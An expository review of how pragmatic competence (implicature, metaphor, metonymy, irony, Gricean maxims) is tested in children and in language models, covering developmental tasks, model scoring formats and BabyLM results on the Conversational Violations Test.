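# Measuring pragmatic competence in language models with tasks from developmental psychology

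## What pragmatic competence is and how it is scored in children and in models

Pragmatic competence is the ability to work out what a speaker means from the words and their context. For example, as a husband heads for the front door, his wife gestures towards a full garbage bag and says, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the garbage out, and most adults would see that at once, although "yes" would answer her literal question about his plans. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) includes this exchange in a test for people and for language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots.

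The wife's speaker intent is what she wants her husband to understand or do. She uses nonliteral language, which includes irony, metaphor, hints and other speech whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. The request she conveys without saying it is an implicature.

Children acquire some of these skills before they start school and others well after. Developmental psychologists have built tasks to find out when each skill appears, and researchers now give the same or similar tasks to language models. The scores depend on what the listener has to work out and, to a surprising degree, on how the tester collects and counts the answers.

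### Grice's maxims and how a listener uses them

The standard account of how listeners get from words to implicatures comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) starts from the observation that people in a conversation usually share some purpose. Grice therefore proposes the cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at each point. He places four groups of norms, the Gricean maxims, under this principle.

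- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Similar expectations apply outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice also mentions politeness, but as a social norm outside his four groups of maxims.

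Speakers break the maxims all the time, and it matters how they do it. A liar breaks Quality quietly and so misleads the listener. Other speakers openly refuse to cooperate ("my lips are sealed"), or face a clash between two maxims, as when a full answer would require a guess. Finally, a speaker may flout a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice. Flouting typically produces an implicature. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter reports that Mr X has excellent English and has attended tutorials regularly, and there it ends. The reader can reason as follows:

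1. The letter contains much less than an employer needs, so the writer has apparently broken the maxim of Quantity.
2. He has not refused to cooperate, since in that case he need not have written at all.
3. Ignorance cannot explain the gap either. Mr X was his pupil, and he knows that the employer wants more.
4. He must therefore have something to convey that he is reluctant to write down, and this makes sense only if he thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy.
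5. He knows that the reader can get this far, and he has done nothing to prevent it. So he has implicated that Mr X is no good at philosophy.

Irony works in much the same way on this account, but with Quality instead of Quantity. A man whose friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival tells people who know the story, "X is a fine friend." His listeners can see that he does not believe it, and that he knows they can see this. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean something related to it, most obviously the opposite.

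Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. For example, a passer-by who tells a stranded driver that there is a petrol station around the corner implies that it is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the implication disappears if the passer-by adds, "but I don't know whether it is open."

Listeners seldom work through five numbered steps. Grice allows that they may grasp an implicature intuitively, provided that an argument could replace the intuition. His account therefore specifies which conclusion a competent listener should reach and what would justify it, but not how a child or a language model reaches it. A correct answer on a test does not show this either.

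### Why irony and white lies involve theory of mind

To work out an implicature, the reader reasons partly about what the writer knows and what he expects the reader to infer. Many researchers therefore connect implicature with theory of mind, the ability to reason about mental states. First-order theory of mind is reasoning about what someone thinks, and second-order is reasoning about what someone thinks another person thinks.

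Panzeri, Mazzaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The atypical pattern of irony comprehension in autistic children*, use a simple case to show why irony seems to need second-order theory of mind. After a very boring party, Ann tells Chloe, "The party was great fun!" If Ann thinks Chloe knows the party was boring, she is joking and expects Chloe to notice. If she thinks Chloe does not know, she is lying. The two cases differ only in what Ann thinks Chloe thinks, so a listener who cannot represent that has no principled way to tell the joke from the lie.

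To understand a white lie such as "I love the gift", an observer has to see that the speaker believes one thing and wants the giver to believe another. Hu and colleagues cite behavioural studies that link children's understanding of white lies to the ability to see that two people can interpret the same information differently, and work that ties moral judgments about white lies to second-order reasoning about false beliefs.

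The evidence connecting theory of mind to pragmatic competence is mostly correlational, and it is mixed. Among the 26 autistic children whom Panzeri and colleagues tested, first-order theory of mind correlated with understanding both ironic criticisms and ironic compliments. They report a correlation with second-order theory of mind only for compliments, while understanding of criticisms correlated with general language ability. With so few children, failing to find a correlation is weak evidence that none exists. Still, other researchers have proposed that language skill drives both irony comprehension and theory of mind, which would make the link between the two spurious. Some kinds of implied meaning probably don't require mindreading either. Some autistic people who find lies and jokes hard to interpret can handle indirect requests and scalar implicatures (inferences from a weaker word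 to the denial of a stronger one, as from "some" to "not all"), and researchers disagree about whether metaphor requires any reasoning about the speaker's mind. A single score for "pragmatics" may therefore combine abilities that don't always occur together.

### Formats for children

In the simplest tests, a child only has to point. The child hears a sentence and picks the picture that fits it, or hears two puppets answer the same question and picks the one whose answer was silly. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 1996 puppet test. Asked "How do you prefer your tea?", one speaker replies "With milk" and the other "In a cup." Pointing requires almost no speech, but it is a forced choice, meaning that the participant picks from a fixed set of answers. A child who guesses between two puppets will be right about half the time.

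In a judgment task, the child says whether a sentence is right or wrong. For example, a puppet might say that some of the horses jumped the fence when all of them did. Children who object have presumably noticed that "some" suggests "not all". Acceptance is harder to interpret, because the child may have missed the suggestion or may have thought the fault too minor to mention.

In an explanation task, the researcher asks the child why a character said what she said. The answer gives much more information than a forced choice, including how the child went wrong. Panzeri and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic children, asked to interpret ironic remarks, tended to rephrase the remark or reinterpret the story so that the literal meaning fitted. A forced choice would have recorded only an error. The drawback of explanation tasks is that a child may understand irony but lack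 the words to explain it.

Eye tracking does not require the child to answer. The researcher records where the child looks while listening, assuming that the gaze follows the child's interpretation. Hu and Frank (2024) note in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that infants of six to nine months look towards objects that an adult names, long before they can name anything themselves. The measure is indirect, because a glance shows which object drew the child's attention and the researcher has to infer why.

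These formats differ in their task demands, which are the skills a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure, such as memory, attention or speech. Hu and Frank distinguish these demands from difficulty. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems adds reading as a task demand.

### Formats for models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and often then on preferences between responses. A reasoning model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

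Probability scoring uses the model's predictions directly. The researcher supplies a context and two candidate answers, and counts the model as correct when it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Nobody asks the model a question about the answers. Since every extra token normally lowers the probability of the whole string, researchers usually correct for length. For a context x and an answer a made of n tokens, the length-normalised log-probability is

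$$S(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

The score is the average log probability of an answer's tokens, each given everything before it. For example, the context might be "What did you have for breakfast?", with "Toast with strawberry jam" as the good answer and "Food" as the bad one, which breaks the maxim of Quantity. The probabilities below are invented, each word counts as one token, and the logarithms are natural.

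| Answer | Probability of each word | Sum of logs | Sum divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast with strawberry jam | 0.10, 0.30, 0.12, 0.67 | −6.03 | −1.51 |
| Food | 0.05 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

Scores closer to zero are better. "Food" has the better raw sum, so the model fails the item. After normalisation, "Toast with strawberry jam" has the better score, so the model passes, although its predictions have not changed.

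Normalisation has its own bias. The geometric mean probability per word in the good answer is about 0.22, so adding any word with a probability above 0.22 would raise the score. A long-winded answer that ends in predictable words can therefore score higher because of its padding, which is a problem in a test of whether models prefer answers of the right length.

Researchers have not agreed on one correction. Some divide by characters instead of tokens. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, objects that this changes the scores of "yes" and "no" because "no" has fewer letters. Another method subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, so that common phrases gain no advantage. These choices can change how models rank against each other. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, scored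 six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in normalisation and several other respects, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

In prompted multiple choice, the model receives the question and a set of numbered options. For the garbage bag example, Hu and colleagues included the request to take it out, the literal reading (she wants to know his plans) and two distractors, one of which is that she wants him to bring friends over. They counted the answer number with the highest probability as the model's choice. They also put the options in five different orders, because a model may favour a particular number regardless of which option it labels. Many companies do not release their models' probabilities, so researchers testing those models have to read the choice from the generated text.

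Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that prompts and direct probability measurements often disagree. Direct probabilities generally did as well as prompts or better on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, and they concluded that a failed prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. But when Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same comparison on scalar implicatures, with 6,000 sets of items and six fairly small models, prompts usually scored higher. The two methods correlated only weakly, typically at 0.10 to 0.25.

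Both methods in Cho's comparison are flawed, however. The direct method checks whether "The movie is not excellent" is more probable than "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good." Speakers have little reason to state what they have already implied, so a low probability for the first sentence may reflect good knowledge of how people talk. In the prompts that offered two readings, the implicature was option 1, so a model that simply favored "1" would have done very well. The two methods do disagree, but this does not show which comes closer to measuring pragmatic competence.

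The remaining format lets the model answer in its own words, which makes grading a problem again. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares hand-classified free answers with four other methods on the same pragmatic items. Scoring the option labels worked best for three of the four models, and free answers worked best for the fourth.

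Hand grading is slow, so many researchers use another model as the grader. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain why a speaker would choose one reply over another, and had GPT-4.1 mark the explanations out of ten against reference answers. Its marks correlated respectably with human ratings, at between 0.65 and 0.85. But GPT-4o, from the same company, had drafted the reference answers. Human annotators rejected about half of the drafts, but the grading may still favor explanations written in that company's style. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a deeper problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which is that the models being tested are also the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

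Reasoning models complicate all of these formats because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model has just written. For question answering, *LUMOS* (2026) includes that reasoning in the sequence whose probability it measures. *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark of pragmatic inference in English and Chinese, instead switches off or minimises the built-in reasoning of models such as Gemini-3.5-Flash so that it does not interfere with the comparison of prompts. Its scores for those models therefore measure their performance in a mode that many users never see.

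Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, and no test format protects against it. Hu and Levy worried that their models had been trained on a set of sentences public since 2018, so they added 222 new items from news articles published in one week of March 2023, after their models' training data ended.

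## The children's tasks: what each one asks and when children pass it

Most tests of children's pragmatic competence are short games or stories built around a single remark. For example, a puppet turns down cereal by mentioning the milk, or an adult asks for "the glass with the antennae". The child shows how she understood the remark by pointing, handing something over or explaining. Children pass some of these tests at three and fail others until eight or later. The age depends partly on the kind of language being tested, but also a good deal on how the child has to answer.

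### Indirect requests and relevance inferences

Children under two respond correctly when a parent asks, "Can you shut the door?" This is weak evidence of pragmatic skill because the sentence names the action, so a child who ignores "can you" will still shut the door. A better test uses a reply that doesn't state the answer. For example, a child asks for a biscuit and her mother replies, "You've had a lot of biscuits already." The child has to assume the reply is relevant to her request before she can understand it as a refusal. Psychologists call this a relevance inference, and it corresponds to Grice's maxim of Relation.

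*3-year-old children make relevance inferences in indirect verbal communication* (Schulze, Grassmann and Tomasello, 2013) reports three studies of such inferences. In the first two, a speaker requested something by praising it ("I find Xs good"). In the third, with 52 three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults, a speaker answered an offer by mentioning something the offer depended on. *How do 3-year-olds use relevance inferencing to interpret indirect speech?* (Abbot-Smith, Schulze and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical item. One puppet says she slept well, and another says she is hungry and would like breakfast. The experimenter shows the child some cereal and some toast, and asks the puppets which they want. The first puppet replies, "The milk's all gone," and the child chooses what to hand over.

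Three-year-olds chose correctly 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A common correction for guessing assumes that a child either understands an item or picks at random. If p is the proportion correct and c the proportion expected by chance, the share of items understood is

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

With p = 0.66 and c = 0.5, k is 0.32, so on this assumption the three-year-olds understood about a third of the items. When psychologists report that children succeed at three, they often mean only that a group of three-year-olds scored above chance.

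Abbot-Smith and colleagues ran their own version with British children aged about three and a half to four, who watched six filmed exchanges between a king and a princess and pointed to one of two pictures. The researchers excluded five of the 48 children in the first study because they pointed to the same side every time, and lost three more to technical errors. The remaining 40 chose correctly 69% of the time, and 32 children in a second study did so 74.5% of the time.

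The 40 children in the first study also took tests of theory of mind, sentence comprehension and general knowledge. When the researchers entered all the scores into one regression, only general knowledge still predicted the relevance score, and it accounted for 18% of the variance on its own. This makes sense, since a child who doesn't know that people put milk on cereal cannot solve the breakfast item however well she reads intentions. Some relevance inferences evidently don't require understanding that someone can hold a false belief, since most children of this age fail theory of mind tests of that understanding but as a group beat chance on the relevance task.

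In the second study, half the children first watched silent clips showing the relevant facts, such as a man pouring milk on cereal. They scored about the same as the others (76% against 73%). But the clips did not raise scores on a quiz about those facts either, so the experiment doesn't show whether more knowledge would help.

Abbot-Smith and colleagues also checked whether performance in the game was related to ordinary conversation. Parents rated their children's everyday conversational skills on eight questions, none about implicature. Across the 72 children in the two studies, the ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.41 with the game scores. Parents are not neutral judges, but this is direct evidence that a forced choice between two pictures can reflect how a child talks at home.

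In older tests, children succeeded much later. *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* summarises a study by Bucciarelli and colleagues, in which the hardest items were remarks such as "Excuse me, I am studying", meant as a request for quiet. Children aged two and a half to three interpreted 38% of these correctly, those aged four and a half to five and a half 43%, and those aged six to seven 68%. Abbot-Smith and colleagues think that three-year-olds do better with the puppets because they have a clear goal, to give a puppet what it wants. The puppet task also offers a narrower choice. A child who hears about the milk only has to connect it with cereal or toast, whereas a child who hears "I am studying" has to work out what the speaker wants changed.

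A child might also pass a request test by acting on whatever the speaker mentions. Kissine, Cano-Chervel and colleagues (2015), in *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts*, designed a game with a Mr Potato Head toy to rule this out. An adult first used a plain statement as an instruction to put a garment on the toy, and later used the same sentence as a comment. Only a child who follows the context will act the first time but not the second. The researchers tested 15 autistic children aged seven to twelve and 20 typically developing children of around three, and concluded that the autistic children understood the requests in context.

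Lewis (2013) argues from evidence of this kind, in *Pragmatic Enrichment in Language Processing and Development*, that children's reputation for excessive literalness rests on quantity words such as "some". She claims that even three-year-olds handle indirect requests well, and that only a lack of conversational experience and world knowledge holds them back. The regression result fits her explanation of what holds children back, but a score of 66% is hard to reconcile with her claim that they handle these requests well.

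### Metaphor

In *Early birds*, Pouscoulous and Tomasello (2020) gave 36 children, all within three months of their third birthday, a choice between two toys. The experimenter asked for one of them with a new metaphor, such as "the dog with the brown shoes" for a toy dog with brown feet. The metaphors used words and facts suited to the children's age, and the children only had to hand over a toy. Pouscoulous and Tomasello concluded that three-year-olds can understand new metaphors under these conditions.

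Di Paola (2019), in *Individual Variation in Metaphor Comprehension and Processing*, added a more tempting wrong answer. She published the experiment with Filippo Domaneschi and Nausicaa Pouscoulous in 2020. In it, 19 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds in Italy moved pictures around a magnetic grid. When the experimenter asked for "the glass with the antennae", the child could take a glass with two straws, a plain glass, or a picture of a glass next to a girl wearing an antennae headband. The last picture matches the words literally. On other trials the experimenter used a literal phrase, such as "the glass with the straws". A child choosing at random would be right 33% of the time.

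| Age | Correct, literal phrase | Correct, metaphor | Metaphor errors that chose the literal match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 77% | 45% | 79% |
| Four | 93% | 56% | 86% |

The evidence that three-year-olds understand metaphor is weak. They scored 45%, but the confidence interval starts at 34%, barely above chance. *Metaphorical Developing Minds*, an earlier conference abstract of the study by Di Paola, Domaneschi and Pouscoulous, included 20 three-year-olds and reported that only the four-year-olds beat chance. Vocabulary does not explain the difficulty, since both age groups scored between 86% and 91% on a test of the words.

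The children's errors suggest that they improved between ages three and four mainly by guessing less, while their literal readings hardly changed. This estimate assumes that children who guess choose evenly among the three pictures, and that only guessers choose the plain glass. At three, about 12% of all metaphor responses went to the plain picture, which implies that another 12% were correct by luck. That leaves roughly 33% of responses as real understanding and 32% as real literal readings. The same calculation for the four-year-olds gives about 50% and 31%. These figures are rough because each age group had fewer than 100 metaphor trials.

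To find the source of the difficulty, Di Paola tested two skills that metaphor seems to need. The first is seeing what two unlike things have in common. Children saw a flying butterfly and a flying bird and had to complete the set with a flying bee. The wrong options included a helicopter and a sleeping bee. Both age groups performed at chance (29% at three and 40% at four), although the four-year-olds' most common mistake was to choose the wrong object with the right property. Children who did better on this test also did better with metaphor. The second skill, accepting another name for something that already has one, matters for the dispute over literal readings.

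### Metonymy

In metonymy, a speaker refers to one thing by naming another that goes with it, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich". Falkum, Recasens and Clark (2016), in *The moustache sits down first*, tested 47 children aged two years nine months to five years nine months, and 27 adults. In one task, the children had to understand new metonyms. In two others, the researchers tried to get them to produce metonyms, first as a short way of picking someone out, and then as a name for a person or animal with a striking feature.

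The adults did better overall, but even three-year-olds understood and produced some metonyms. Falkum and colleagues suggest that a metonym may be easier for a young child to say than a full description. "The moustache" is shorter than "the man who has a moustache", and a child can use it for a stranger whose name they don't know.

Their odder finding is that comprehension seemed to get worse with age. The older children tended to choose literal interpretations of some metonyms. This should not happen if children simply become better at working out what speakers mean, and the finding has become important evidence in the argument about literal readings.

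### Idioms and white lies

An idiom test gives the child a set phrase, usually inside a short story, and asks what it means or which picture fits. For example, the child might hear that a girl "spilled the beans" about a surprise party, then choose between a picture of her telling the secret and one of beans on the floor. Xie and He's *An empirical study on native Mandarin-speaking children's metonymy comprehension development* reproduces a 2020 timetable by Colston that puts hyperbole at three to six, irony at three and a half to eight, and metaphor at four to eight. Idioms and proverbs start latest, at five and later.

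Children probably come to understand idioms late because reasoning about the speaker often isn't enough. The words "spill the beans" don't themselves suggest revealing a secret, so a child must either have learned the phrase or work out its meaning from the story. A low score may therefore reflect a gap in vocabulary. New metaphors differ in this respect, because no child can have memorised them.

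Whether a child passes a white-lie task, such as a story in which a girl praises an unwanted present, depends heavily on the question asked. A child can answer "Was it true?" by comparing the remark with the facts, even while thinking that the speaker made a mistake, but has to identify a motive to answer "Why did she say it?" Panzeri and colleagues describe a study by Kaland and others in which adolescents with Asperger syndrome heard stories with white lies, irony, misunderstandings and double bluffs. The adolescents had trouble when asked to justify a character's mental state. An age for understanding white lies therefore means little unless we know which question the children answered.

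### A timetable of development

The table lists the youngest ages at which children have had some success, which are usually well below the ages of reliable success.

| Phenomenon | Classic task | Youngest age of success | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests, relevance inferences | Decide what a puppet wants after "The milk's all gone" | Three | Choice of two objects or pictures |
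| Metaphor | Find "the dog with the brown shoes" or "the glass with the antennae" | Three, but close to chance when a picture matches the literal words | Choice of objects or pictures |
| Metonymy | Work out whom "the moustache" refers to | Three, for some items | Choice, gaze or naming |
| Idioms | Match a set phrase to its figurative meaning | About five | Choice or explanation |
| White lies | Explain why someone praised an unwanted gift | Depends on the question | Judgment and explanation |
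| Irony | Interpret a remark that clashes with the story | About five, with full understanding as late as eight | Questions about the speaker's meaning and attitude |
| "Some" | Judge a sentence with "some" when "all" is true | Often after the preschool years; earlier in simpler tasks | Judgment |
| Maxim violations | Choose between a puppet that keeps a maxim and one that breaks it | Preschool years | Choice of two puppets |
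| Strange Stories | Explain why a character said something untrue | School age | Explanation |
| Loopholes | Recognise or invent a way to obey a request's words but not its intent | Early school years | Judgment or free response |

The row on maxim violations covers several designs. In one by Eskritt, Whalen and Lee, children aged three to five needed help to find a hidden sticker and chose which of two puppets to ask. One puppet always followed the maxim being tested, and the other always broke it. The children never had to comment on anyone's speech, and they had a good reason to prefer the cooperative puppet.

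The order of the rows is uncertain. In the timetable that Xie and He reproduce, irony starts half a year before metaphor, but Panzeri and colleagues put the start of irony at about five, two years after the toy-dog result for metaphor. Both could be fair summaries of their evidence, since each age depends on the test used.

### The dispute over a literal stage

From the 1960s to the 1980s, many psychologists concluded that children go through a literal stage. In the studies Di Paola reviews, children took metaphors literally before eight or nine, began to recognise nonliteral meanings at about eight, and mastered metaphors only in adolescence. In a well-known 1976 experiment, Winner, Rosenstiel and Gardner gave children aged six to twelve sentences such as "The prison guard was a hard rock" and asked what they meant.

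Pouscoulous (2011) argued in *Metaphor* that such results may have little to do with weak pragmatic skills. A child may lack the words to explain the sentence about the guard, may not know that people describe unfeeling characters as hard, or may never have thought about what guards are like. When researchers removed some of these obstacles, children succeeded at a much younger age.

The age at which children first seem to understand metaphor varies by about five years, depending on the task. When children had to explain or paraphrase metaphors, psychologists put the first real understanding at about eight. Di Paola notes that more child-friendly methods found signs of it at five, in a 1989 study by Waggoner and Palermo, and then at three. Pouscoulous and Tomasello asked children only to hand over a toy, and the children who passed had just turned three. But three-year-olds were still at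 chance in a 2005 study by Özçalışkan that also used a simple format. *Some Pieces Are Missing*, a study of how children use "some", reviews the same pattern in other areas. Preschoolers struggle when they have to explain a sentence or judge whether it is true, but three-year-olds often do well when they can act out the answer or pick a picture.

In the metaphor comparison, the sentences changed along with the format, so their effects can't be separated. "The dog with the brown shoes" depends on a visible likeness, while "The prison guard was a hard rock" depends on a likeness between a material and a personality. Separating the effects requires two kinds of response to the same sentence, which Koeder and Falkum (2016) collected for metonymy with Norwegian children. In one example, the children heard a sentence that used "vacuum cleaner" to mean a woman with a vacuum cleaner, and saw pictures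 of the woman and the machine. When they had to choose, they did not pick the woman significantly more often than the machine, but they looked more at the woman as the sentence unfolded. Koeder and Falkum take the gaze as evidence of an ability that appears several years before full, conscious comprehension.

The children may have looked at the woman simply because people are interesting. But both measures used the same sentence and pictures, so easier words cannot explain this contrast.

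If children have the ability this early, the literal answers of older preschoolers need another explanation. Falkum and colleagues proposed that growing awareness of language leads children to overemphasise literal meanings. Falkum's 2022 account of nonliteral language centres on conventions. On this view, children have the necessary pragmatic skill early, but as they learn which meanings their community attaches to words, they come to hold speakers to those meanings. A two-year-old has few firm expectations about the word "moustache", while a five-year-old knows what it means and may object to hearing it used for a man. Children would then go through a stage of answering literally even though they can infer what speakers mean.

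The account explains why comprehension of metonymy could fall with age, which improving skills alone would not explain. It also fits the fact that children understand idioms late, because an idiom's figurative meaning is itself a convention they have to learn.

Some of the best evidence that children object to words they think are wrong comes from a test without figurative language. In Di Paola's test, the experimenter first called a picture a lollipop and later asked for "the candy". Three-year-olds found the right picture 77% of the time, compared with 98% when the name stayed the same. When they refused the new name, they corrected her 72% of the time ("no, this is not a candy, it's a lollipop"). Rubio-Fernández and Grassmann (2016), in *Metaphors as second labels*, found a related problem in a game of pretend where children had to hand over "the train with the hat". Three- and four-year-olds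 managed this when the hat was a plain building block. When it was a toy dog, which already had its own name, both groups did worse and only the four-year-olds succeeded.

But this reluctance about names cannot be the whole explanation. Di Paola's four-year-olds accepted the second name 96% of the time and never protested, yet they chose the literal picture for metaphors about as often as the three-year-olds did. Metaphor also lacks the clear dip that metonymy seems to show. Metaphor scores in Di Paola's study rose slightly between ages three and four, and Spanish-speaking children tested with both pictures and gaze improved steadily with age. Attachment to conventions may affect some kinds of nonliteral language more than others, or the dip may depend on the particular metonyms.

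However, children may pass the easier tasks because those tasks measure less. With two toys and no dog in shoes, a child only has to find the closer match. She might choose a toy with brown feet for its colour alone, without working out why anyone would call feet shoes. Di Paola's headband picture makes this shortcut much less useful, and her three-year-olds did little better than chance. Her metaphors, like those of Pouscoulous and Tomasello, depend only on physical likeness, so success with them is little evidence that a child would understand the prison guard metaphor. *Climbing the metaphor ladder*, a study of 176 children, distinguishes these abilities by offering four answers to each metaphor: a literal one, an unrelated one, a physical interpretation and a mental one.

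The reply is right about what a correct choice between toys can prove, but preschoolers are more capable than it implies. In an experiment with 128 three- and four-year-olds, children who were told that invented objects called "daxes" are suns inferred that daxes light up rather than let out water. They inferred what the objects do without any visible likeness to go on. Many also referred to the metaphor when explaining their answers, although older studies suggested that children their age would take it literally.

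## Spotting the odd answer: the Conversational Violations Test and small language models

To find the meaning behind a flouted maxim, a listener must first notice that the speaker has said something odd. Surian, Baron-Cohen and Van der Lely (1996), in *Are children with autism deaf to Gricean maxims?*, tested this first step with the Conversational Violations Test. A child hears a tape of three puppets talking. One puppet asks a question, the other two answer, and the child says which one gave the silly answer. For example, when asked "What games do you know?", one puppet replies "I know how to play football" and the other "I know your name." The child does not have to work out what the second puppet might have meant.

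The test has 25 of these dialogues, five for each of five maxims. Two of the maxims, to say enough and to avoid redundant information, come from Quantity. The other three are Quality, Relation and an added maxim of politeness, and the test does not cover Manner.

Surian and colleagues wanted to know whether autistic children have a specific difficulty with conversation, separate from grammar. Most of the autistic children performed at chance, while all the typically developing children and all those with specific language impairment (a disorder of language itself) did better than chance. Among the autistic children, success on the test was associated with the ability to attribute false beliefs to other people. The eight typically developing children, whose mean age was between six and seven, were included only as a control group, but almost thirty years later their scores became the human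 baseline for a test of language models.

### Models with a child's supply of words

Askari and colleagues gave the test mainly to very small models from the BabyLM project, which runs a yearly competition to train the best model on roughly as much language as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate this at two to seven million words a year, including overheard speech. Over twelve years, that comes to 24 to 84 million words, which the organisers rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A second limit of 10 million words corresponds to the first two to five years. On the same estimate, a six-year-old has heard 12 to 42 million words, so the eight children's exposure falls between the two limits.

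The training text only roughly resembles what children hear. In the first competition, 31% of it was film subtitles and 5% was child-directed speech. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists a newer version with about 28% child-directed speech. It also limits competitors to roughly ten passes through the text, because children do not hear the same sentence hundreds of times.

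These models can do well at other things. The winners of the first competition outscored Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, on the organisers' tests. Those tests mostly covered grammar and language understanding and had little to do with conversational norms.

### From 25 dialogues to 2,250 items

Twenty-five items are too few for a benchmark, so Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more. In one original dialogue, the question is what a puppet would like to buy in a shoe shop. "A pair of trainers" is the good answer and "A pair of shoes" the silly one. GPT-4 turned this into a template and wrote four new versions, including one set in a toy shop with the answers "A teddy bear" and "A toy". Doing this for every dialogue produced 125 in all, and GPT-4 then reworded each question twice to make 375. Two of the researchers checked these by hand for unnatural wording, words too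 hard for a child, and differences between the two answers unrelated to the maxim. Assigning the names Leslie, Joan and Thomas to the speakers in six arrangements then brought the total to 2,250.

The researchers used probability scoring with the length correction described earlier. They tested four model designs, each trained at both BabyLM limits. Two of them learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so the researchers had to approximate an answer's probability by hiding its words and seeing how well the model restored them. For comparison, they also tested OLMo-1B, a base model with one billion parameters, trained on three trillion tokens of text.

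Guessing would score 0.50. The last column gives 95% intervals for the children's scores, on the assumption that all their answers were independent.

| Maxim | BabyLMs, 10 million (average) | BabyLMs, 100 million (average) | OLMo-1B | Eight children | Interval for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity: say enough | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43–0.72 |
| Quantity: avoid redundancy | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.88 |
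| Quality | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Relation | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Politeness | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.98 |
| All items | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.90 |

Individual BabyLMs scored between 0.50 and 0.70 overall. The best was a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words. Training on ten times as much text raised the average score on the two Quantity maxims by 10 to 12 points, but hardly changed the average on politeness.

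The wording of the answers probably explains some of the pattern. In the items on saying enough, the silly answer is often a vague, common phrase such as "A toy" or "Some animals". A model that favours common words will choose it whatever the question. This might explain why one of the smallest models scored 0.33 on these items, well below chance. The quality items have the opposite bias. Their silly answers include doing homework "on a dragon's back", which would be improbable in almost any conversation, so a model can pass without learning that speakers ought to be truthful. Askari and colleagues acknowledge that word frequencies may have influenced the scores. One check would be to subtract each answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question.

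The Relation items are less open to this objection. "My socks are green" is an ordinary sentence and is silly only as a reply to a question about the weekend, so a model has to connect the answer to the question. The averages on these items rise steadily with the amount of training text.

Politeness is the odd case because models trained on more text scored lower. The GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.80, the one trained on 100 million scored 0.76, and OLMo-1B scored 0.67. Askari and colleagues suggest that more varied text introduces alternative patterns. For example, internet text includes many rude replies, so a model trained on a large part of it may give "It looks awful" a high probability as an answer to "Do you like my new haircut?" even if it has no trouble recognising rudeness.

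OLMo-1B is far less capable than current leading models. Askari and colleagues chose it because they had limited computing power, and they cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 already matched people at understanding implicatures in a Chinese sitcom. The children's lead over OLMo-1B is therefore a result about a small base model and does not show a limit on what language models in general can do.

### How precise the child baseline is

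OLMo-1B scored 0.76 on the items about saying enough, and the children scored 0.58. Askari and colleagues describe this as the model surpassing the children, but the children's score comes from only 40 answers (eight children, five items each), of which about 23 were right.

The textbook margin of error is unreliable for samples this small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. Wilson's interval is a better choice. For a proportion p from n answers, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

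$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p = 0.58 and n = 40, this gives 0.573 ± 0.146, or roughly 0.43 to 0.72. The children could have been guessing on these items or doing nearly as well as OLMo-1B.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 40 answers are not independent. A child who misunderstands what "silly" means will tend to get several items wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that two answers from the same child have a correlation of 0.2. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 40 answers carry as much information as about 22 independent ones. The interval becomes 0.38 to 0.76, which reaches OLMo-1B's score. It still ignores the uncertainty from having only five dialogues.

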